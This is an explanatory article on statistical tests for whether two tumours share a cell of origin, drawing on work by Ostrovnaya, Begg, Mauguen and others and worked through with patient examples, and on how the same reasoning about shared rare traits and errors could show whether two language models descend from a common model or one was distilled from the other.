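# Testing whether two AI models share a common ancestor from the rare traits they share

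## Why a shared rare trait is evidence of common origin

Clonality testing uses statistics to decide whether two tumours in one patient grew from the same cell. Pathologists sequence DNA from both tumours, list the mutations they share, and estimate how often tumours with separate origins would overlap that much. Computer scientists face a similar question about language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model built from an existing one, or trained to imitate it, tends to share its peculiarities, including its mistakes. Whether those peculiarities can prove a link depends on how often unrelated models share them.

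### Two tumours in one patient

The US National Cancer Institute's dictionary defines a somatic mutation as a change to DNA that happens after conception. It can happen in any cell except sperm and egg cells, so parents do not pass it to their children. Within the body, however, every cell that descends from the altered one normally carries a copy. Some somatic mutations cause cancer, but many have no noticeable effect.

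When cancer cells spread to another organ and grow there, the new tumour is called a metastasis. For example, breast cancer cells that spread to the lung form a lung tumour made of breast cancer cells (NCI, *secondary cancer*). A person who has had cancer can also develop a new one that doesn't come from the first. NCI's *second primary cancer* lists earlier chemotherapy or radiation, certain inherited mutations, and tobacco smoke among the risk factors. Statisticians call such a tumour independent of the earlier one.

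Treatment depends on whether a second tumour is a new cancer or has spread from the first. A 2026 case report, *Therapeutic misalignment averted by clonal evolutionary evidence*, describes a patient who had been free of lung cancer for 44 months when a tumour appeared in the liver. Doctors first took it for an early bile duct cancer that surgeons could remove. Sequencing then showed that the liver tumour shared 16 of the lung tumour's 20 mutations, and doctors changed the diagnosis to advanced lung cancer.

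Ostrovnaya, Seshan and Begg (2015), in *Using Somatic Mutation Data to Test Tumors for Clonal Relatedness*, explain why shared mutations can be evidence that two tumours have a common origin. A metastasis inherits the mutations of its founding cell, so it shares some mutations with the original tumour. Independent tumours can resemble each other only by chance. Both tumours keep mutating after a metastasis separates, so even a true metastasis differs from its source. A mutation is called a match if both tumours have it and private if only one does. The same terms can be used for any trait that can be recorded as present or absent, such as a particular wrong answer from a language model.

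### The arithmetic of a match

Suppose a mutation has a marginal rate of p, meaning that it occurs in a fraction p of all tumours of the relevant kind. The null hypothesis of the test is that the two tumours are independent. If they are, each has the mutation with probability p, and both have it with probability p².

Now suppose that both tumours inherited the trait perfectly, so that each has the mutation exactly when their common ancestral cell had it. The ancestral cell had it with probability p, and therefore both tumours have it with probability p. Dividing the probability of a match under common origin by its probability under independence gives the likelihood ratio:

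p / p² = 1/p

Among a million pairs of tumours, a mutation seen in one tumour in a thousand would appear in both members of about one pair if the tumours were independent, and of about a thousand pairs if inheritance were perfect. The ratio for that mutation is therefore 1,000. For a mutation seen in one tumour in ten, the ratio is 10. For one seen in nine out of ten, it is only 1.1, so a match provides almost no evidence of common origin.

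The doctor multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. If the odds were 1 to 100 in favour of metastasis, a match with a ratio of 1,000 raises them to 10 to 1. Ratios from several matches can also be multiplied together if the traits occur independently, so three matches on traits with a frequency of one in ten are as strong evidence as one match on a trait with a frequency of one in a thousand.

Perfect inheritance is an idealisation because it rules out private mutations, which are found in only one of the two tumours. Ostrovnaya and colleagues replace it with a clonality signal, ξ, the probability that a mutation arose before the tumours separated. Independent tumours have ξ = 0. For a mutation of frequency p, the probability of a match becomes ξp + (1 − ξ)p², and the likelihood ratio falls from 1/p to ξ/p + (1 − ξ). If ξ is 0.25, the ratio for a match on a one-in-a-thousand mutation is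 about 251 instead of 1,000, and for a one-in-ten mutation it is 3.25 instead of 10. Each private mutation multiplies the evidence by 1 − ξ, or 0.75 in this example. A rare match can therefore outweigh a fair number of private mutations, but a common match can outweigh only a few.

### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model computes each next piece of text from the text before it. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it does. They start at random values, called the initialisation, and training then adjusts them. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, so the student's developer doesn't need the teacher's weights.

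Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, list several ways two models can be related. One may be a fine-tuned version of the other, one may contain parts cut from the other, or both may be fine-tuned versions of a third. These are all cases of weight descent, in which one model's weights derive from the other's or both derive from a common ancestor's. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their random initialisations were independent, even if they were trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other.

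Under this definition, a model's initialisation corresponds to the founding cell of a tumour. An investigator who has both models' weights can look for traces of a shared initialisation. But many commercial models are available only as a service that returns answers, so the investigator has to find the traits in those answers.

Several kinds of dispute now depend on evidence of common origin. Some developers release weights under licences that restrict what others may do with derived models, and Zhu and colleagues give licence enforcement as one use for their tests. Weights can also leak. In October 2026, intruders at the AI hosting company Fireworks reached the unfinished model weights of a few customers, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), published by the Chinese news site DoNews. Distillation does not require stealing weights, and the complaint is usually that a customer broke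 the provider's terms of service. US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) describes researchers' objections to the lack of evidence for an earlier accusation of this kind.

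### Unknown rates and a list without end

The 1/p argument requires a value for p, and Ostrovnaya and colleagues found that most mutations have no good estimate. A few mutations are common enough for their rates to be well known, but most have been seen in only one patient or none. They took their rates from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data, and gave any mutation not seen before a rate of one divided by the number of patients examined so far. That rate is probably too high, which makes the test cautious.

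The other difficulty is that DNA can mutate in too many ways for anyone to list them all, and a test would need that list to account for every mutation that could have occurred but did not. Ostrovnaya and colleagues avoid needing the list by using a conditional test, which considers only the mutations seen in at least one of the two tumours.

The rate of even a well-studied mutation depends on which tumours are counted. Kader, Zethoven and Gorringe (2022), in *Evaluating statistical approaches to define clonal origin of tumours*, give the example of PIK3CA, a gene mutated in 36% of breast cancers overall, 45% of the luminal A subtype and 9% of the basal subtype. If each figure were the rate of one specific mutation, a match would favour common origin by a factor of 2.8 using the overall rate, 2.2 using the luminal A rate and 11 using the basal rate. They ask how finely to divide the reference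 set of tumours, a question with no general answer.

Both difficulties also arise with a language model's answers. A model asked for the year of an obscure treaty may give any of hundreds of wrong years, describe a different treaty, or invent one. Nobody can list every wrong answer to an open question, and finding out how often models in general would give a particular one requires asking many of them.

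Multiple-choice questions limit the possible wrong answers to a few, but the rate at which models choose each one is still unknown. Assuming that they choose at random badly underestimates how often they agree, because some wrong options are more attractive than others. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give a third. On a second collection, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement can be even higher in a narrow subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and reports that those which failed a question picked the same wrong option 87%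 of the time on average.

The chance rate of agreement greatly affects the strength of the evidence. Suppose that two models give the same wrong answer to each of twenty independent questions, and that a copied model would always repeat the original's error. If the chance rate is one third, each match multiplies the odds of common origin by 3, and the twenty together multiply them by about 3.5 billion. If the chance rate is 60%, each match multiplies the odds by about 1.7, and the twenty together by about 27,000. This is still considerable evidence, but assuming a rate of one third when the true rate is 60% would overstate it by a factor of more than 100,000.

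Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that connects this problem to the tumour argument. Two models judge the same false claims and wrongly accept them at rates p₁ and p₂. The probability that both accept a given false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. When both rates equal p, this reduces to p² + ρp(1 − p). It equals p² when ρ is 0 and p when ρ is 1, the same two extremes as for independent and perfectly inherited mutations. A little algebra shows more: it is the match probability from the tumour model, ξp + (1 − ξ)p², with ρ in the place of ξ.

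The tumour model sets ξ, the clonality signal, to zero for tumours with separate origins, but the corresponding number for language models is well above zero. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models with public weights, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. They found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. If two models each err on 10% of claims, they would both err on 1% of claims under strict independence, 3.3% with a correlation of 0.26, and 4.2% with a correlation of 0.36. A joint error is therefore about four times as likely within a family as under strict independence, but only about 1.3 times as likely as between families. When Ostrovnaya and colleagues simulated related tumours, the stronger of their two clonality signals was 0.25. A tumour test applied to these language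 models with one average error rate would find roughly that much signal between different families.

Some of this correlation comes from the questions. If every model gets the same ten of a hundred questions wrong and the other ninety right, each model errs 10% of the time, yet any two models err together on ten questions rather than the one expected from the average rate. Using the error rate for each question separately would give those ten matches no weight, because p is 1 for each of them and so is 1/p. The relevant rate is therefore that of a particular wrong answer to a particular question, which can be estimated by putting that question to a reference panel of other models.

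The panel used to estimate how often models share a trait by chance has to resemble the two models being tested. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more errors than weak ones do, even across different companies and designs. In their collection of 71 models, agreement rose by about 5.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of accuracy in either model, and sharing a developer added 2.2 points. A panel of weak models would therefore tend to underestimate the chance rate for two strong ones.

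### Four reasons why two models may be alike

A match can arise by chance, and the rates measure how likely that is. Errors in the data can also create false matches. Kader and colleagues warn that an inherited variant will appear in both of a patient's tumours, so a laboratory that mistakes it for a somatic mutation will make independent tumours look related. Similarly, if the answer key to a question is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will seem to share a rare mistake.

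Two models can also share a rare trait because they were trained on the same data. If a false statement appears on many web pages and two developers train on those pages, both models may repeat it even if neither developer used the other's model. The closest parallel in oncology is convergence, in which tumours that began in different cells come to carry similar alterations. Kader and colleagues describe this in kidney cancers in people with an inherited fault in the gene VHL, and they note that two tumours in one patient evolve in the same body under similar pressures. Convergence complicates the tumour test, but something like it is normal for language models, because their developers draw on much of the same public text. It probably accounts for a good part of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured.

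Weight descent, the explanation that corresponds to a common founding cell, can leave very strong traces in models' answers. Two models from Meta's Llama series, one of which appears to be a version of the other extended to handle images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues found even higher agreement between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. Both failed on about 3,100 questions, or about 22% of the total, and gave different wrong answers on about four of them. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Chance can't plausibly explain this much agreement, but the agreement alone doesn't establish whether one model descends from the other or somebody mixed up the leaderboard's records.

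The remaining explanation for a shared rare trait is distillation, which has no counterpart in tumours because one tumour does not pick up another's mutations through exposure to what the other produces. In the model of Ostrovnaya and colleagues, two tumours share a mutation either because both inherited it from an ancestral cell or because it happened twice. A student model, however, can start from its own random weights and still acquire the teacher's traits by training on its text. A pathologist who has ruled out coincidence and convergence can therefore infer a common cell of origin, but an investigator who has ruled out chance and common training data for two models still has to choose between weight descent and distillation. The choice matters because a licence on the weights may cover weight descent, while terms of service may cover distillation.

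## A colon tumour, a lung tumour and one shared mutation

*Differentiation of primary and metastatic tumours* (Kunze, Frank and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient who had two colon cancers and a tumour in each lung at the same time. Colon cancer often spreads to the lungs, so each lung tumour could have been either a metastasis or a new lung cancer.

The investigators first tested KRAS, a gene that is often mutated in colon cancer. The two lung tumours had different KRAS mutations, which suggested that they had separate origins. But the left lung tumour and the colon cancer labelled T3 had the same KRAS mutation, G12D, which occurs in about 8% of colon cancers. The investigators then sequenced many more genes and found five further mutations in T3. The left lung tumour had two areas that looked different under the microscope. The mucinous area had four further mutations, and the tubular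 area had the same four and two more. None of these matched the five in T3.

Ostrovnaya and colleagues used this patient to introduce their 2015 test. They had the impression that pathologists usually call two tumours related if they share a mutation in a well-known cancer gene, and they wanted to know whether this is justified. They also needed a way to weigh one match against nine or eleven private mutations.

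### An earlier test that needed no rates

The same research group already had a test for an older kind of data. A person inherits one copy of each chromosome from each parent, and a tumour can lose part of one copy. Pathologists look for this loss, called loss of heterozygosity, at a fixed panel of markers, places where the patient's two copies differ. The test in *Statistical tests for clonality* (Begg, Eng and Hummer, 2007) counts the markers where both tumours have lost the same parent's copy. A higher count is stronger evidence of common origin.

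To measure how surprising a count is, they adapted Fisher's exact test, a standard method that compares an observed overlap with all the overlaps possible for the same totals. *Clonality*, Ostrovnaya's (2022) guide to the group's software, gives a simulated example with 20 markers. One tumour has ten losses and the other has nine. All nine are at markers the first tumour has also lost, and on the same parent's copy. Nine losses can fall on 20 markers in 167,960 ways, and ten of those put all nine among the first tumour's ten. If every way is equally likely, the chance is 1 in 16,796. Each loss also has a one in two chance of affecting the same parent's copy as in the first tumour, which makes 1 in 512 for all nine. Multiplying the two chances gives the guide's p-value, about 1 in 8.6 million.

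This calculation doesn't need the rate at which tumours lose any marker, because if all markers have the same rate, every arrangement of the losses is equally likely. Begg and colleagues warned that their results should be treated with caution because rates may differ between markers. Ostrovnaya, Seshan and Begg (2008) write in *Comparison of properties of tests for assessing tumor clonality* that the test produces too many false positives when rates vary widely.

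For example, suppose 90% of tumours lose each of ten markers and 10% lose each of ten others. An average tumour then has ten losses. If all twenty markers had the same loss rate, two independent tumours with ten losses each would share five losses on average. With the actual rates they share 8.2 on average, because both have usually lost the markers that most tumours lose. The 2008 paper proposed a likelihood ratio test that uses a separate rate for each marker. The test was valid in simulations, but with the usual number of markers it detected considerably fewer related pairs.

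Sequencing showed that mutations can't be assumed to be equally likely, because some occur in one tumour in twelve and others have occurred in only one known patient. It also replaced the fixed panel of markers with an unknown number of possible mutations. In Kunze and colleagues' patient, T3 has six mutations and the mucinous area has five. If 10,000 mutations were possible and all equally likely, independent tumours with these totals would share at least one about 0.3% of the time. If a billion were possible, the probability would be about three in 100 million. The result depends almost entirely on how many mutations are possible, and neither figure is right for KRAS G12D, which two independent colon tumours would both have with probability 0.081², or about 0.66%.

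### The chance that an observed mutation is a match

The 2015 test first divides the observed mutations into set A, the matches, and set B, the private mutations. In the comparison of T3 with the mucinous area, A contains only KRAS G12D and B contains nine mutations. Each mutation i has its own marginal rate pᵢ, which the test assumes is known. The clonality signal ξ is the same for all mutations in a pair of tumours but can differ between patients.

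As before, a mutation with rate p is a match with probability ξp + (1 − ξ)p². Mauguen, Seshan and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Probability of Clonal Relatedness of Pairs of Tumors*, also give the probability that it is private:

2(1 − ξ)p(1 − p)

A private mutation must have arisen after the tumours separated, which explains the factor 1 − ξ. The factor 2 is there because either tumour may be the one that has it. Adding the two formulas gives the probability that the mutation appears in at least one tumour, ξp + (1 − ξ)p(2 − p).

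If the tumours are independent, ξ is zero. The probability of a match is then p², and the probability that at least one tumour has the mutation is p(2 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that a mutation is a match, given that it occurs in at least one of the two tumours:

q = p² / p(2 − p) = p / (2 − p)

For KRAS G12D, q is 0.081/1.919, or 0.042. For a rare mutation, q is about half of p, because the mutation is nearly twice as likely to appear in at least one of two tumours as in one particular tumour.

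This formula does not include the number of possible mutations, so the conditional test can be run without knowing it. In an unconditional test, every mutation that neither tumour has multiplies the evidence for common origin by 1 + ξp/(1 − p). With ξ at 0.25 and a rate of 0.0004, the factor is only 1.0001, but 10,000 such mutations together multiply the evidence by about 2.7. The real number is far larger, since Mauguen and colleagues point out that the protein-coding part of the genome alone has billions of places where a mutation could occur.

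Absent mutations count as evidence because related tumours spent part of their history as a single tumour, so they have fewer distinct mutations between them than two independent tumours would. The conditional test discards this information and uses only whether each observed mutation is a match or private.

### Weighing matches against private mutations

The next step is to compare a related pair with an independent one. For a given ξ, dividing the match probability by the probability of appearing in at least one tumour gives the chance that an observed mutation is a match. Dividing that chance by q gives the likelihood ratio for a match, and the same steps give the ratio for a private mutation. If θ stands for ξ/(1 − ξ), the two ratios are:

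match: (θ/p + 1) / (θ/(2 − p) + 1)

private: 1 / (θ/(2 − p) + 1)

With ξ at 0.25 and p at 0.001, a match multiplies the evidence by about 287 and a private mutation multiplies it by about 0.86. Without conditioning, the figures are 251 and 0.75. Both are 0.875 times the conditional figures because a pair with this much common history is 12.5% less likely than an unrelated pair to show any given rare mutation in either tumour. The conditional test removes that factor from every observed mutation.

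Multiplying the ratios for all the observed mutations and taking the logarithm gives the test statistic of Ostrovnaya and colleagues:

S = Σ log(θ/pᵢ + 1) − Σ log(θ/(2 − pᵢ) + 1)

The first sum covers only the matches in set A, and the second covers all the mutations in A and B. A match on a rare mutation adds a large term to the first sum. All rare mutations count almost equally in the second sum, since 2 − p is close to 2 for each.

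The formula depends on ξ, which is unknown in advance, so the test uses its maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed pattern most probable. This estimate is 0 if no mutations match and 1 if they all do. Otherwise, a computer searches for it.

Choosing the most favourable ξ after seeing the data inflates S, even for independent tumours. Ostrovnaya and colleagues allow for this by simulating thousands of independent pairs. For each pair, they make every mutation found in the patient's tumours a match with probability qᵢ and private otherwise, then estimate ξ and calculate S as they did for the patient. The p-value is the proportion of simulated pairs with an S at least as large as the patient's. The published formula counts only strictly larger values, but the paper's reported p-values require counting ties as well.

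### The p-value for the colon and lung tumours

With only the first KRAS result, the observed set has one mutation, and it matches. The estimate of ξ is 1, and the likelihood ratio is 1/q, or about 24. Each simulated pair either matches on G12D, which gives the same S, or does not, which gives an S of zero. The p-value is therefore q, which Ostrovnaya and colleagues report as 0.042, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

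The further sequencing raised the p-value to 0.063 for the mucinous area and 0.067 for the tubular area. The reason is that every private mutation is another place where independent tumours could have matched by chance. KRAS G12D has the highest rate of all the mutations in the comparison, so a match on any of the others would have given a larger S. The p-value is therefore the probability of at least one match of any kind:

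1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₘ)

Here m is the number of mutations observed. The paper's table lists a rate of 0.004 for each of the others, so q is about 0.002 for each. The formula gives 0.059 with nine private mutations and 0.063 with eleven. The reported values are slightly higher, probably because of rounding in the rates and random variation in the simulation. Each rare private mutation adds about 0.002 to the p-value, and the fifth raises it above 0.05.

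If the tumours had shared one of the rare mutations instead, and KRAS G12D had been private, the p-value would have been about 0.018. Both cases have the same ten mutations and the same number of matches, so the p-values differ only because a different mutation matched.

The likelihood ratio falls much more steeply than the p-value rises. With nine private mutations, the best estimate of ξ drops from 1 to about 0.12 and the ratio from 24 to about 1.4. With eleven, the ratio is about 1.2. These ratios use the value of ξ most favourable to relatedness. If half of the mutations in related tumours typically arose before separation (ξ = 0.5), the mucinous comparison would favour independence by more than 4 to 1.

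A p-value near 0.06 and a ratio of 1.4 are compatible because they measure different things. About 94% of independent pairs with these ten mutations would have no match, so even one weak match is unusual. But it would also be fairly unusual for related tumours to match on one common mutation and have nine private ones. The p-value does not reflect this because it is calculated assuming the tumours are independent.

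The two areas of the left lung tumour share five mutations, including KRAS G12D, and have two private mutations. The same method gives a p-value of about one in a hundred billion, far too small for a few thousand simulations to measure. Neither T1 nor the right lung tumour shares any mutation with the other tumours, so every comparison involving them has a p-value of 1. Mauguen and colleagues note that this holds however many private mutations there are. The test can therefore provide evidence of common origin but not of independence, a limitation that later work on larger groups of patients addressed.

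The calculation for this patient also used colon cancer rates for both tumours, although a new lung cancer would acquire mutations at lung cancer rates. If the mutation's rates in the two organs are p₁ and p₂, the chance of a match under independence, q, becomes p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂). For example, if KRAS G12D occurred in 4% of lung tumours, q would be 0.028 instead of 0.042. Ostrovnaya, Mauguen and colleagues later adapted the test for tumours in different organs in *Testing tumors from different anatomic sites for clonal relatedness*. Their version has two alternatives to independence, a common origin in the first organ or a common origin in the second. Investigators also need suitable reference data for each organ. *Molecular analysis of the evolutionary history of endometrial and ovarian carcinoma*, a study of patients with the inherited condition Lynch syndrome, used separate reference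 series for tumours of the womb and of the ovary.

### Three matches in a prostate cancer

The second patient of Ostrovnaya and colleagues had prostate cancer. In *Tracking the clonal origin of lethal prostate cancer* (2013), Haffner, Mosbruger and colleagues described a man who was diagnosed with the disease at 47 and died of it at 64. They sequenced the whole genomes of three metastases from the autopsy and found 85 mutations in protein-coding DNA that all three shared. They then searched the prostate, which surgeons had removed about 17 years earlier, for the source of the metastases.

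Haffner and colleagues examined nine separate areas of cancer in the stored tissue, P1 to P9. Only P1 had the metastases' mutations in the genes PTEN and TP53. It also had their mutation in a third gene, SPOP. P1 measured 2.2 by 1.3 millimetres and looked less aggressive than the cancer around it. They concluded that the metastases came from P1. This surprised them because isolated cancers of this appearance had shown no ability to spread.

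The 2015 paper gives rates of 0.004 for the PTEN mutation, 0.008 for TP53 and 0.023 for SPOP. The corresponding values of q are 0.0020, 0.0040 and 0.0116, so independent tumours would match on all three about once in ten million cases. The metastases from the autopsy also had a rearrangement of a fourth gene, ATRX, that P1 lacked, but one private trait makes little difference to evidence this strong. Ostrovnaya and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for P1 against the metastases.

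The evidence on P6 and P8 is harder to interpret. Both had the SPOP mutation but none of the other three alterations. The test gives a p-value of 0.02 when either is compared with P1 or any metastasis. Ostrovnaya and colleagues therefore suggested that P1 might not be the only part of the original cancer related to the metastases. Haffner and colleagues had also suggested that P1, P6 and P8 might be linked, but the DNA from the old tissue was too poor to settle the question.

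The p-value of 0.02 depends heavily on how little of the genome Haffner and colleagues could examine. They searched the stored tissue for alterations already found in the metastases, so they could not have detected mutations private to P6 or P8. The comparison also left out the other 82 coding mutations of the metastases. If P6 had turned out to have none of those 82, and each had a rate of 0.004, its p-value against a metastasis would have risen from 0.02 to about 0.17. One more rare match would have greatly strengthened the evidence for a link. A conditional test can leave out mutations that neither tumour has, but it needs an unbiased list of those that either one has.

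The number of comparisons also matters, and Ostrovnaya and colleagues did not adjust for it. If the eight areas other than P1 were all independent of the metastases and of each other, there would still be about a 17% chance that at least one had the same SPOP mutation. The chance that two or more had it would be only about 1%, but P6 and P8 count as a single coincidence if they came from one tumour.

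### Mutations that nobody has seen before

Most of the private mutations in the colon and lung tumours had never appeared in the reference data. A rate of zero would make any match on them infinitely strong evidence, so the test needs a positive rate. The rule already described sets it at 1/N, where N is the number of cases including the current patient. In the colon example the rate is 0.004, or about 1 in 250 cases. The software guide generalises the rule to (X + 1)/(n + 1) for a mutation seen in X of n reference cases.

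This estimate is usually too high because investigators estimate a mutation's rate only after seeing it in the new patient. A tumour may have a few dozen of the billions of possible mutations, most of which are extremely rare. Any that occur in the new patient get an estimated rate of at least 1/N, even if their true rates are thousands of times lower. If a mutation's true rate is one in 100,000 and N is 250, two tumours that share that mutation and have no others get a p-value of 0.002 instead of the correct 0.000005. Overestimating the rate makes a chance match seem more likely than it is, so the error favours the conclusion that the tumours are independent.

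The rule also limits how strong the evidence from a single match can be. With N cases in the reference collection, a match on a previously unseen mutation has a q of about 1/(2N), however rare the mutation really is, so a collection ten times as large allows evidence ten times as strong. The same limit would apply to a wrong answer that no other language model in a reference panel has given.

With a large collection of earlier cases, a single shared mutation can be evidence of a common origin, as it was for one patient in the software guide. She had an invasive breast cancer with 23 mutations and an earlier-stage lesion with 17, and they shared only one. That mutation was absent from 1,020 earlier cases, so the rule gives it a rate of 1 in 1,021. Although 38 mutations were private to one growth or the other, the p-value was 0.014 and the likelihood ratio was about 20. The estimate of ξ was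 only 0.049, so the two growths would have separated early. The tumours that shared KRAS G12D had only nine private mutations, but their likelihood ratio was just 1.4.

For the colon and lung tumours, the rule even determines whether the p-value falls below 0.05. If the true rate of each unseen mutation were 0.0004 instead of 0.004, the nine private mutations would raise the p-value only from 0.042 to 0.044, and the result would be significant. But the likelihood ratio would hardly change, because it depends on the rate of the shared mutation and very little on the rates of the private ones. The evidence for a metastasis is therefore weak at either rate, and the 0.05 threshold exaggerates how much depends on the rule.

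Laboratory errors matter more when the shared mutation is very rare. Ostrovnaya and colleagues warn that normal cells can contaminate a sample, that processing can create false mutations, and that sequencing can miss a mutation present in only a few of the tumour's cells. Suppose such errors produced a false match in one in a hundred pairs of independent tumours. A match on a mutation with a q of 0.002 would then be more likely to come from an error than from coincidence, and the p-value accounts only for coincidence. Ostrovnaya and colleagues therefore caution against basing a definite diagnosis on one match among many mutations, even if the matching mutation is rare. They recommend testing enough genes to find several mutations in every patient.

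### How often the test is wrong

Ostrovnaya and colleagues checked the test on simulated tumours, for which they knew the right answer. They assumed 10,000 possible mutations, few enough to run the unconditional test as well. A few mutations had a rate of 10% and the rest were rare. When tumours had ten mutations on average, for example, 20 of the possible mutations were common and the other 9,980 had a rate of 0.08%, so a typical tumour had two common mutations and eight rare ones. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and recorded how often the p-value was below 0.05.

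The rows of the table with ξ = 0 are for independent tumours, so they give the false positive rate. The other rows are for related tumours and give the test's power, the proportion of related pairs it detects.

| Mutations per tumour | ξ | Average matches | Correct rates | Random errors in rates | Rare rates ten times too high | Strongly correlated mutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
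| 5 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.17 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.60 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2.41 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 5.28 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

With correct rates, the test wrongly called independent tumours related in 1% to 3% of cases, below the intended 5%. The p-value can take only a few values when there are few mutations. With five mutations per tumour, independent pairs averaged 0.10 matches, so about nine in ten had no matches and a p-value of 1.

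The test's power depends on the number of mutations as well as on ξ. With five mutations per tumour and a ξ of 0.1, the test missed nearly two thirds of the related pairs, many of which had no matching mutations. With 20 mutations per tumour and a ξ of 0.25, it missed only 1%.

Ignoring the absent mutations only slightly reduced the test's ability to detect related pairs. To compare the conditional and unconditional tests fairly, the researchers adjusted both to give exactly 5% false positives. With ten mutations and a ξ of 0.1, the unconditional test detected 60% of related pairs and the conditional test 59%. The largest difference in any setting was two percentage points.

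Random errors in the rates raised the false positive rate slightly, the opposite of the effect of the rule for unseen mutations. The false positive rate reached 6% with 20 mutations per tumour. The researchers chose errors roughly as large as the uncertainty in a common mutation's rate when the reference data cover 500 to 1,000 patients.

Overestimating the rates of all rare mutations tenfold almost eliminated false positives but also reduced power. With ten mutations per tumour and a ξ of 0.1, power fell from 0.57 to 0.37. A pair of tumours here has about 15 distinct rare mutations, each with an assumed rate of 0.008 instead of 0.0008. At that rate, independent tumours would share at least one of them about 6% of the time, so a single rare match is no longer significant at the 5% level. With five mutations per tumour, there are fewer rare mutations and their assumed rate is lower, so one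 match is still enough and little power is lost.

The test also assumes that mutations occur independently within a tumour, which isn't quite true. Some mutations, such as those in BRAF and NRAS in melanoma, rarely occur together because either one is enough to disrupt the same process in the cell. In the simulations, mutual exclusion like this changed the test's power and false positive rate only slightly.

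When mutations were strongly correlated in the simulations, power fell considerably, but false positives stayed at or below 5%. Mutations that tend to occur together can make one coincidence look like several, but they also provide less separate information, and the second effect was larger. With ten mutations and a ξ of 0.1, power fell to 0.40 at a correlation of 0.9, shown in the last column of the table. At a correlation of 0.3 it was 0.56, almost the same as without any correlation.

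To see which of these cases is realistic, Ostrovnaya and colleagues calculated correlations between commonly mutated genes in four cancers. Three quarters of the gene pairs had correlations below 0.15 in breast cancer, 0.19 in prostate cancer and 0.32 in lung cancer. Correlations were highest in colorectal cancer, where a quarter of the pairs were above 0.50 and the maximum was 0.86. The researchers expected correlations between individual mutations to be lower than those between whole genes.

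These correlations are all between different mutations in the same tumour. The simulations did not include independent tumours that resemble each other more than the rates predict, for example because they developed under similar conditions, but the table shows how the test would perform on them. If unrelated pairs had as many extra matches as a ξ of 0.1 produces, the test would classify 57% of them as related with ten mutations per tumour and 81% with 20, so more data would make this error more frequent. At a ξ of 0.25, close to the correlation that Gorbett and colleagues found between different families of language models, the figures are 89% and 99%.

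## Forty-nine women with cancer in both breasts: from a p-value to a probability

When a woman has cancer in both breasts, doctors usually assume that the two tumours arose independently. Surgery or another local treatment may then be enough. If one tumour is a metastasis of the other, she needs drugs that reach the whole body. Begg, Ostrovnaya and colleagues (2018), in *Contralateral breast cancers*, tested the assumption of independence on 49 women from the archives of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. They sequenced 254 genes that are often mutated in breast cancer. In six women, the two tumours shared at least one mutation.

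The 2015 test gives all 43 of those women a p-value of 1, even though one had three private mutations and another had 18. Mauguen and colleagues wanted a method that distinguishes such cases, because each further private mutation makes a common origin less likely. They also warn that the absence of a match doesn't prove independence. Related tumours must share some alteration, but it may lie in a part of the genome that the laboratory did not sequence.

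### Adding a base rate

A p-value describes how often independent tumours would look at least this similar. A doctor wants to know how likely it is that a particular patient's tumours are related, which also depends on how common related pairs are. Mauguen and colleagues use π for the proportion of related pairs among patients of the relevant kind. If L is the likelihood ratio for a patient's mutations, Bayes' rule gives:

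probability of common origin = πL / (πL + 1 − π)

The likelihood ratio from the conditional test depends on ξ, which is unknown for any particular pair. The 2015 test uses the value that fits best. Mauguen and colleagues instead average the ratio over the values ξ takes among related pairs, which vary because tumours that separate later share more. This random-effects model assumes that −log(1 − ξ) has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The transformation keeps ξ between 0 and 1.

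A computer then searches for the values of π, μ and σ that make all the patients' mutations, taken together, most probable. Pairs with several rare matches are almost certainly related, so they provide most of the information about ξ. The distribution of ξ determines how many related pairs should have no matches, and π includes those pairs too.

### The six women with a match

In *An EM algorithm to improve the estimation of the probability* (2019), Mauguen, Seshan and colleagues applied the model to the 49 women and estimated π at 0.059, or about one woman in 17. In three of the six women with a match, the two tumors shared at least one mutation that occurs in fewer than one in a thousand breast cancers. In the other three, the tumors shared only H1047R, a mutation in the gene PIK3CA that occurs in 13.7% of breast cancers.

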